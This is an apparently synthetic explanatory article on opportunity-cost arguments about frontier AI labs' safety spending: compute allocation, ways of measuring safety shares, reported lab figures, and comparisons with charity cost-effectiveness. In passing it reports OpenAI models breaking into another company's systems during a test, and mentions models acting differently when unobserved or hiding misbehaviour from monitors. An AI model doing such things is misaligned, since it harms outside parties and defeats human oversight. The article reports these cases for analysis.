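# Opportunity-cost arguments about safety spending at AI labs

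## What the arguments say and what a lab's compute can be used for

People who make opportunity-cost arguments about safety spending claim that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) should spend less on making its models safe, because the same resources would do more good elsewhere. The arguments concern frontier labs, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable general-purpose models. These labs use money, staff and compute, which here means the processing capacity available to a lab over a given period, mostly from AI chips in data centres. Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. It uses all three resources, which leaves less for other work.

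Every activity in any company has an opportunity cost, and that fact alone is not enough to determine how much to spend. The arguments also include claims about what other uses of the resources are worth and what a lab owes to the people its models might harm.

### One block of chips for one month

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips to assign for the next thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for one type of Nvidia chip in estimating what AI companies spend on training. At $2 an hour, the lab's chip-hours would cost $14.4 million.

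Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into three uses, and the block can go to any of them. Customer compute runs models for outside users, including people on free plans. Capability research aims to produce stronger models, and most of it happens outside the final training runs for named products. Denain and Wu put such final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and at 22.6 and 12.3 percent for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. So a capability team that got the block would probably use the month to test ideas. A safety team might use it to test whether a new model will help someone break into a computer network, or to study whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

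Some work falls under more than one of these uses. Labs run their own models internally, and compute that helps an engineer write code counts toward whatever the engineer is working on. Safety work sometimes also makes a model more capable (capability spillover). Part of the cost of safety falls under the other two uses. For example, a lab that has a second model check the first one's output while customers use it pays for the extra compute (monitoring overhead).

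### Opportunity cost and the terms around it

The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best alternative use that its owner gives up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's use of the block could have either earned the lab $30 million from customers, after other costs, or given a capability team $20 million worth of progress. If the lab gives the block to safety research for that month, the opportunity cost is $30 million, not $50 million, because the chips could have done only one of the two jobs.

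The counterfactual use of the chips is what would happen to them if safety did not get them, and it need not be the best alternative. If the lab's executives would have given the block to a struggling video product worth $5 million, then the lab gains $5 million by taking it from safety. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call in January 2026 that new chips go first to the company's own AI products, then to research and development, and that the rest serve customers of Azure, its cloud business. By that account, a chip that the research teams gave up would most likely go to a cloud customer, even if another use were worth more.

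Marginal value is what one more unit adds, which can differ from the average value of all units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for paying customers. That is an average of almost seven dollars of revenue per dollar of serving cost. Our block need not earn seven times its price, because a lab tends to serve the most valuable demand first, and the next 10,000 chips would go to customers who would pay less. Gan assumes that the marginal unit of customer compute is worth half the average unit, but this comes from the square-root formula he chose for the value of services, which nobody has measured. The marginal value of safety research may fall as teams exhaust the obvious tests, or rise for a while if a project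 is useless below a certain size.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A month-long safety experiment with a 1 percent chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise do $4 billion of damage has an expected value of $40 million, more than the $30 million from customers.

Whether the lab sees it that way depends on who would bear the damage. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. If $3.5 billion of the damage would fall on hospitals and banks that never dealt with the lab, the lab's own loss is $500 million, the experiment is worth $5 million to it, and giving the block to customers appears to be the better use. But customers' use can also benefit outsiders. When a hospital uses the model to diagnose patients sooner, the patients gain too, so the $30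 million understates what the customers' use is worth to everyone. A comparison that includes externalities for only one of the two uses will be wrong.

### Why a chip can cost more than its price

If chips were freely available to rent, the gap between the block's $30 million value and its $14.4 million rental price would not last. The lab would give this block to safety, rent another for its customers, and keep renting until another block was worth no more than its price. In general, the opportunity cost of using a block for safety is the smaller of *v*, the value of the best use that safety displaces, and *r*, the price at which the lab can get an identical block in time. When chips are easy to rent, that is the ordinary rental price. If the only identical block available this month costs $25 million, the opportunity cost is $25 million, and if none is available at any price, it is the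 full $30 million.

Labs have recently been closer to the scarce case. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill the gap typically costs more per unit. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) cites chips rented from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month. Some sellers may also be holding back capacity. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic struggles to get enough from the big cloud providers, which increasingly regard it as a competitor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicts in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there will not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand. Executives raising money for data centres have reasons to say compute is scarce,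 so their companies' actions are better evidence. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

The opportunity cost of compute can also be lower than its purchase price. Anthropic owes minimum payments on many of its contracts whether or not it uses the chips, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. A lab that has to pay for chips but has too few customers to use them gives up very little by using some of them for safety research, however much they cost.

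### Money, compute and staff

Over a few months, a lab mostly cannot convert its resources into one another at a fixed rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures from the prospectus showing that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Yet it was short of chips, because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A safety grant of $14.4 million to a university would not have affected Anthropic's customers that month, while a safety experiment on our block of chips might have affected them considerably. Converting chips into money is easier but indirect, because the lab usually cannot return the chips and has to sell what they produce.

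Even compute is not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic describes its chips as one fungible pool, but Gan notes that the company also warns it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

Staff need compute to be of much use. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who weren't working on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their work. A safety team in that position would gain less from ten more staff than from more compute.

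How far extra staff can make up for missing chips is a question that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *K* is research compute, *H* is staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is now the price of a unit of compute. When staff become 1 percent dearer relative to compute, the ratio of compute to staff rises by σ percent. A σ above 1 means that the two replace each other fairly easily. A σ near zero means that more of one without more of the other achieves almost nothing. Their first model gives 2.58. In their second, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so that the compute required grows with those models,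 and σ comes out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data cannot settle which model is right. For want of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, and their headcounts do not separate researchers from other employees.

Their data also stop in 2024, and they assume that AI had done none of the research work up to then. But in September 2026, Anthropic's own Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so compute now does part of what staff used to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the question as open and suggests a cheap way to learn more by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anyone setting a safety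 budget could ask the safety team the same question.

### Three arguments for giving safety less

The outside-use argument holds that the resources would do more good outside the lab.

1. Money that the lab did not spend on safety would in fact go to a good cause outside it, such as public health. (Empirical: a claim about counterfactual use.)
2. A single scale, such as lives saved in expectation, can measure both the harm that safety work averts and the good that the outside cause does. (Moral.)
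3. On that scale, the marginal dollar does more good in the outside cause than in the lab's safety work. (Empirical, once someone has fixed the scale.)
4. A lab ought to put its resources where they do the most good, and has no special duty to deal first with risks of its own making. (Moral.)

Conclusion: the lab should move money from safety to the outside cause until the last dollar does equal good in both.

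This argument applies better to money than to compute. A lab can donate cash immediately, but it can use its compute to help an outside cause only by selling the output and donating the proceeds, or by letting people who work on the cause use its models for free.

The delay argument is about time and access. It depends on catastrophic risk, the probability of very large harm from AI. That harm may be human extinction, loss of human control over AI or something less, and the figure in the third premise varies with which harm is meant.

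1. Compute for safety comes out of capability research or customer compute, so stronger models arrive later or people get less use of the present ones. (Empirical.)
2. Earlier and wider use of AI would bring large benefits, for instance medical treatments for people who would otherwise die before they arrive. (Empirical.)
3. The safety work forgone would have lowered catastrophic risk only slightly. (Empirical.)
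4. It is right to compare these effects by expected value, even where the benefits go to some people and the risk falls on everyone, including people not yet born. (Moral.)
5. So compared, the benefits are worth more than the safety forgone. (Mixed: the sizes are empirical, the weights moral.)

Conclusion: the lab should shift compute from safety to capability research and customers.

The delay in the first premise need not be proportional to the compute used for safety. In one scenario Gan works through, halving the share of compute used for capability research lengthens an 18-month development period by 4.1 months.

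According to the reinvestment argument, revenue and a lead now will pay for more safety later.

1. Compute that goes to customers or capability research now raises the lab's revenue or its lead over rivals. (Empirical.)
2. The revenue or lead will last, and will buy more safety later than the lab gives up today. (Empirical.)
3. When the time comes, the lab will spend it on safety. (Empirical: a prediction about the conduct of the people in charge.)
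4. Later safety work can stand in for earlier work, because the worst harms will not have happened yet and the research does not need the intervening years. (Empirical.)
5. The lab may expose people to more risk now in return for less risk later. (Moral.)

Conclusion: the lab should spend less on safety now and more later.

People who run labs have voiced parts of this argument. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", since AI systems can help make better ones. Brockman suggested that the lab with the most compute will win if the models improve at a similar pace, and thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it automates the improvement of its own models. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei hopes that Anthropic's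 size will help him steer the industry, which is a variant of the second premise with influence in place of money. These remarks bear on the first two premises, but none of them amounts to a case for spending less on safety.

### Capability research has an opportunity cost too

Each argument can also be made, in a similar form, against capability research. The money spent on stronger models might do more good in public health. Chips used for experiments are unavailable this month to people who could use them for work that current models already do well. And a lab could serve customers first, then use the revenue to fund more capability research.

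Microsoft has given investors a figure for this kind of cost. Hood said on the same call that Azure's growth would have been over 40 percent if the company had given Azure all the graphics chips that came online in the previous two quarters, instead of keeping some for its own products and research. She forecast growth of 37 to 38 percent for the next quarter. At OpenAI, ten current and former employees told The Irish Times that the company had moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research still uses most of the company's compute.

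Every use of a lab's compute has an opportunity cost, including safety research. The case for cutting safety research rather than capability research therefore also depends on the empirical claim that the last block of chips used for safety research does less good than it would in capability research. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the customers who went short were competing mainly with the training of new models, other research and the company's own use of Claude.

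## How much AI labs now spend on safety

The most informative public figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. Other published numbers measure different things, such as the cost of monitoring at OpenAI, the number of people in safety jobs at four labs, and the share of the labs' publications that are on safety topics. These figures are easy to confuse because each is a fraction of a different total.

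### How to measure a safety share

A safety share is safety spending as a fraction of a stated total. To calculate it for compute, a lab needs a record of what its chips did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload's chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data in a database. The company would then give each type of chip a weight, because newer chips do more per hour, and sort the workloads by purpose. The weights can change the share considerably. A safety team with 6 percent of the chip-hours, on chips half as fast as everyone else's, would have only about 3 percent of the processing capacity.

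The choice of total can matter just as much. Suppose a lab has ten of the 10,000-chip blocks from the earlier example. Over one month, 34,000 of its 100,000 chips serve customers, 60,000 do research, and 6,000 stand idle or await repair. Of the research chips, 12,000 carry out the final training run for a new model and 3,600 do safety research. The lab could truthfully report any of three safety shares:

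| Total | Chips in the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research, leaving out the final training run | 48,000 | 7.5 percent |
| All research | 60,000 | 6.0 percent |
| All compute | 100,000 | 3.6 percent |

Safety research has the same 3,600 chips in every row. Someone judging an opportunity-cost argument needs at least the last two figures, because extra chips for safety could come from capability research or from serving customers.

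The share of "all compute" that a lab spends on safety depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers rent most of theirs. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, and if SpaceX counted them in its own total, its safety share would look smaller than it is. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, as Gan describes it, covered only the compute the company had secured by then, so the pledged amount becomes a smaller fraction of OpenAI's compute each time the company adds chips.

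A team's share of compute spending can also differ from its share of the calculations performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for experiments lose more time to gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging than chips used for a final training run. A safety team that mostly runs small experiments may therefore account for a larger share of the spending than of the calculations.

The measurement period matters because research compute rises and falls with the big training runs. If the lab in the table finished its training run and switched the 12,000 chips to serving customers, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6 to 7.5 percent without any additional safety work. A year, or the time from one major model to the next, would be a better period than a week.

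Monitoring overhead is probably best reported separately from safety research. Suppose 4,000 of the lab's customer chips run models that check conversations for misuse. If the lab adds these to the 3,600 chips doing safety research, it can report spending 7.6 percent of its compute on safety instead of 3.6 percent. Both are safety spending, but monitoring mainly limits harm from present models and grows more or less automatically with use, while research might produce methods that work on later models. Larsen and Dean offer a hypothetical disclosure as a template on the AI Futures Project's blog, in which safeguard classifiers (the models that screen for misuse) take 4 percent of compute and research other than capability research takes another 4 percent. A lab with those numbers could double its reported safety share by combining them.

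### What to count as safety

Capability spillover makes it hard to say which work counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. If the lab in the table has another 3,000 research chips on such work, counting them as safety would raise safety's share of the lab's research compute from 6 percent to 11 percent.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a way to distinguish capability work from safety work. Their definition is meant for laws or voluntary agreements that slow capability research, so it has to hold up when companies rename projects to get around it. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, because it would leave the company no room to use its remaining compute for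 safety. Their own rule excludes narrowly defined safety work and counts doubtful cases as capability work, because they consider it better to wrongly restrict a harmless project than to let a capability project through.

This rule gives a low estimate of how much a lab spends on safety. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense when the aim is to slow capability research. But a lot of safety work needs few chips, so a measure that leaves it out would miss some of what the lab does.

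Safety spending is even harder for outsiders to measure. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference), but has more difficulty telling safety research from capability research. Labs are also mixing the two more than they used to. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had moved safety work deeper into the process of building its models, which presumably makes that work harder to count separately.

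### Anthropic's 6 percent and 12 percent

Anthropic released its figures on 17 September 2026. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things that the public might want to track: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute, including the share that goes to safety.

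Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the fullest press account of that part. Between 13 and 20 July, 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, which included alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12 percent went to safety projects. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes both figures the same way, and Gan also reads the 6 percent figure as a share of research compute in one week.

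Other reporters described the figures differently. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", and Scripps News reported much the same. This is very likely a mistake. Anthropic reported separately on monitoring its agents, saying that it screens every action they take and had blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. The total also covers only research compute, not the chips that serve customers. And 6 and 12 percent are shares of different totals, so they don't form a range.

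The two shares together also put a limit on how much of the research compute the agents directed. If they directed a fraction *p* of it, and safety took a share *q* of the rest, then

12*p* + *q*(1 − *p*) = 6.

Agents can't have directed much more than half of the research compute, because safety's share of the rest can't be negative. If they directed a quarter, safety's share of the rest was 4 percent. As agents take on more of the research, the overall safety share might therefore rise towards 12 percent even if no one's priorities change. But it might not rise at all if people first handed over the kinds of safety work that suit agents best.

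Converting safety's share of research compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to research. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If research took all the rest, 62 to 73 percent, then safety research came to about 3.7 to 4.4 percent of all compute. Free users and the company's own everyday use of Claude also need some of that compute, which would lower both figures. The calculation also combines data from one week in July with accounts that cover a longer period, so it can only support a rough estimate of around 4 percent.

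Anthropic says that its figures are conservative because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Westover and Sheffield recommend the same choice for doubtful cases. The company also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. Both are reasons to think that 6 percent understates the effort, but the figure could also overstate it, because Anthropic picked the week and sorted its own projects, and any company would like its safety share to look respectable. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics such as these, which would help make the sorting more reliable.

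### OpenAI's 20 percent

In August 2026, OpenAI began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra cost.

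It would be easy to take this to mean that OpenAI spends 20 percent of its compute on safety, more than three times Anthropic's figure. But the 20 percent is a ratio of added compute to covered compute. If the system covers a fraction *c* of the compute that a lab was using before, monitoring takes up

0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*)

of the new total. With a tenth of the compute covered, this comes to 2 percent. With three tenths covered it is 5.7 percent, and if the system covered everything it would still be only 16.7 percent. Without a figure for *c*, nobody outside OpenAI can say where in this range the company falls. The result would also be a share for monitoring alone, and would tell us nothing about how much OpenAI spends on safety research.

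Some safety measures change what a lab does but use hardly any compute, so they would not appear in the share of compute devoted to safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI placed its Astra model under tighter security in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction still had an opportunity cost, but measuring it would require valuing both the work for Astra and the work that replaced it.

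### Staff

The best-known count of safety staff is an estimate by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist requested it for a 2026 article, which Mint republished, after the labs declined to provide numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four labs together had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up at most 3.4 percent of staff.

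OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none of them offered a better number, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing AI risk as their day job.

This is a fair point about the method, since 2,000 engineers who each gave a tenth of their time to safety would do as much as 200 full-time staff, and a search for people with safety jobs would miss them all. But Glass.ai also counted generously in some ways. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and may not be employees. It also counted security work and efforts to keep chatbots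 from worsening users' mental health, while the press accounts of Anthropic's 6 percent list only alignment, interpretability and evaluation work.

Even if Glass.ai missed one safety worker for every one it found, safety workers would still make up less than 7 percent of staff. But that total includes salespeople, lawyers and office staff, so the share among researchers and engineers is probably higher, perhaps considerably.

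The labs could settle most of this themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, recommends that companies track how many researchers they employ, how they divide compute among uses, and how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues think the first two are relatively straightforward to track, and that recording people's time, for instance with time-tracking software, takes somewhat more effort. Of these, the time records would answer Anthropic's objection. Where a company regards such figures as commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that it report them confidentially to a government, which could then publish industry totals.

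The columnist thought the labs' silence about staff suggests that safety may not be the priority they claim it is. This seems like weak evidence, because the silence could just be habit. The columnist also notes that the labs keep quiet about how they build their models and what data they train them on.

### Money

Published accounts of AI companies' spending have so far had no line for safety. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of the three companies for which it could find enough data:

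| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42 percent | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| Compute for running models | 28 percent | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| Staff | 30 percent (includes other costs) | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| Other | included above | 27 percent | 15 percent |

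The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents both companies had to publish before going public. The figures for Anthropic are less certain. Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of the company's own projections, adding an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, and calls the result somewhat speculative.

The breakdown allows a rough estimate of a safety budget in dollars. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If safety research had used 6 percent of that, as it did in one week of July 2026, its compute would have cost $246 million, or about 2.5 percent of everything the company spent that year. Salaries would add to that. Anthropic's safety share may well have been different in 2025, so it would not be surprising if the true figure were half or twice as large.

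### Publications

Papers and blog posts are the easiest evidence to collect, and probably the least reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Its author gave only the titles to Gemini, a language model, and had it estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capability or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. The safety share of output rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised the author, given Anthropic's reputation.

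These trends may not reflect internal effort, mainly because labs keep most of their capability research secret. Suppose a tenth of a lab's projects concern safety, and the lab publishes eight in ten of its safety results but only two in ten of the others. Out of 100 projects, it would publish 8 on safety and 18 on other subjects, so safety would make up 31 percent of its publications. If the lab then became more open about its products, that share would fall with no change in the research. The author suggests that something like this may explain the decline in Anthropic's share, since the teams behind products such as Claude Code may have become more vocal.

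The three collections also differ. DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its frontier models, which lowers its safety share. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate blog, so a count of its main site will miss them. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so two or three more safety posts in a year could change its trend. The author acknowledges that a major paper and a short post each count as one item. Pre-release testing and monitoring may also produce no publications.

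### Whether the spending is enough

The share of compute that goes to safety research limits what a lab could gain by cutting that research. If Anthropic had moved all of its safety research compute to capability research in that week of July, capability research would have grown from 94 to 100 percent of research compute, an increase of 6.4 percent. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so the extra compute would speed up progress by about 3 percent. Doubling the safety share would slow it by about the same amount. The opportunity cost of safety research at its present size is therefore fairly small compared with the lab's other uses of compute, although the benefit of that research could be small too.

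A 6 percent share doesn't show whether a safety team has enough compute. A team that gets all the compute it can use might need only 6 percent, and a team that gets half of what it asks for might also end up with 6 percent. It would help to know how many requests the lab turns down and what those projects would have tested. Fortune (2024) got this kind of information about one OpenAI safety team from people who knew about its declined requests, and it is better evidence of whether that team had enough than any percentage would be.

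It is also unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters more. The $246 million estimated above is more than MiniMax spent on compute for all of its research in nine months. If the open problems in safety are roughly fixed in size, a lab that doubles its compute every year could solve them with a shrinking share. But safety research may have to grow along with capability research if every stronger model brings new problems or needs larger experiments to test. Gan assumes in his model that what a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its compute rather than the amount. He also assumes that half of the learning in his starting scenario needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn from studying the models it already has in use, and a compute share would not include that half.

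Chan and colleagues think that safety research may be harder to speed up with AI than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. If so, a lab's safety work could fall behind its capability work even if the share of effort it put into safety stayed constant.

Anthropic's 6 percent is not directly comparable with the proposal that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, because that proposal also covers ethical use. Anthropic also says it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on slowing down. It chose the 6 percent while competing with other labs, and it may think a larger share would be right if they raised theirs too.

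In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that all frontier companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, auditors could confirm a large cut in capability research, but the error could exceed a lab's entire safety research budget. To verify a safety share that small, auditors would need to look more closely at the safety projects themselves.

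## Whether the money would do more good outside the lab

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief than they do. He started from the claim that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and added the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer thought that neither the distance to the child nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference.

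The outside-use argument applies Singer's principle to a lab's budget. Renting the block of 10,000 chips for a month costs $14.4 million. If a charity can save a child's life for $5,000, the same money would save 2,880 children. But the principle alone doesn't require the lab to donate, because safety research is also an attempt to prevent deaths. If the research prevents enough of them, the lab would give up something of comparable moral importance by donating. So the lab needs to estimate how many deaths each use of the money would prevent.

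Such estimates are central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where an extra dollar does the most good. Effective altruists still disagree about AI, with some giving to malaria charities and others to AI safety research. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* recounts that two of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, bonded as doctoral students over which charitable causes could do the most good.

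### The price of a life

The usual source for the cost of saving a life is GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives four estimates, from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. Each is an average for the money GiveWell directed to one programme from 2022 to 2024.

The case for moving money from safety to these programmes rests largely on the quality of the evidence. GiveWell rates the evidence for three of them as exceptionally strong and for the fourth, vitamin A supplements, as very strong. Nobody can run a comparable trial of whether safety research prevents human extinction. A safety team can show that it found a flaw in a model, but not how many people would have died otherwise. The need outside the lab is also clear. More than four million young children die each year in low- and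 middle-income countries, and GiveWell calculates that 87.5 percent of those deaths would not occur if death rates were as low as in rich countries.

These programmes also seem to have room for more money. GiveWell's *All Categories Blogs* report that the organisation expected to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and that it could use more in 2027. A lab that cut its safety research and gave them the savings could be fairly confident of saving thousands of lives.

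### What a billion dollars of safety work would have to achieve

Suppose that a sum *B* could go either to a charity that saves a life for *c* dollars or to safety work that lowers the probability of a disaster. If the disaster would kill *N* people, the two uses save the same number of lives in expectation when safety work lowers the probability by

Δ*p* = *B* / (*cN*).

With $1 billion and a price of $5,000, the charity saves 200,000 people. If the disaster is human extinction and only the 8 billion people now alive count, safety work matches the charity by cutting the probability by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. GiveWell's own prices give similar results:

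| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cut in extinction risk that saves as many (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 0.0036 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 250,000 | 0.0031 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222,000 | 0.0028 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 | 182,000 | 0.0023 |

These numbers look very small, but whether safety work can reach them depends on how large the risk is. At a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI, the billion dollars would have to remove 1/400 of the risk to match the charity. At a 0.01 percent risk, it would have to remove a quarter. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should give to the charity, because even eliminating the risk would save only 8,000 lives in expectation.

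The comparison also depends on the disaster being extinction. Suppose the worst that AI could do is help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Safety work would then have to lower the probability of that pandemic by 2 percentage points to match the charity, which is 800 times the reduction needed if the disaster were extinction. Few people would believe that a billion dollars of research could do that. A lab that defends its safety budget by this calculation therefore relies on the claim that AI could kill nearly everyone, or on benefits other than lives saved.

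Counting lives is a crude measure. GiveWell's programmes mostly protect children under five, who have most of their lives ahead of them. If saving a child adds 60 years of life on average, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person now alive, the required cut rises by half, to about 0.0038 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out injuries, economic losses and everyone not yet born, and including them would lower the figure.

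### How well anyone knows these numbers

GiveWell's cost figures are also estimates, and GiveWell revises them. In trials, vitamin A supplements reduced deaths among young children by 19 percent on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of 1 to 11 percent in the places it models. It still considers the supplement programmes it funds highly cost-effective.

In its largest grant so far, GiveWell directed $276 million to malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and estimated that they would prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. It expected the money to pay for 92 million nets but thought half of them would have reached people anyway. Estimates for safety research need a similar correction. If another lab or a university would soon have made the same discovery, the lab's money only made it happen sooner.

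Other donors' experience suggests a somewhat higher cost per life saved. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimates that the more than $1 billion it had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations had saved over 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 per life, although some of the money probably bought benefits other than saving lives. At that cost, the required cut in extinction risk falls to 0.00125 percentage points.

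The plausible prices differ by a factor of about three. Estimates of how much safety research changes the probability of extinction could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, and there is no experiment to narrow them, so the answer depends mostly on the size of that effect. Safety work could even raise the risk, since it may speed up capability research through spillover or give executives false confidence in a dangerous model. Suppose a billion-dollar programme has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by as much. The expected reduction is 0.002 percentage points, and the charity does more good at a price of $5,000.

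### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad has written several papers against calculations that assign enormous value to reducing extinction risk, mainly those that also count everyone who might live later if humanity survives. If there would be 10 quadrillion future people, a billion dollars of safety work would only need to cut the risk by two billionths of a percentage point to match the charity. Almost any safety project would meet that standard, which is a reason to doubt the calculation.

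In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), Thorstad shows that this result depends on what happens to the risk afterwards. Suppose that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

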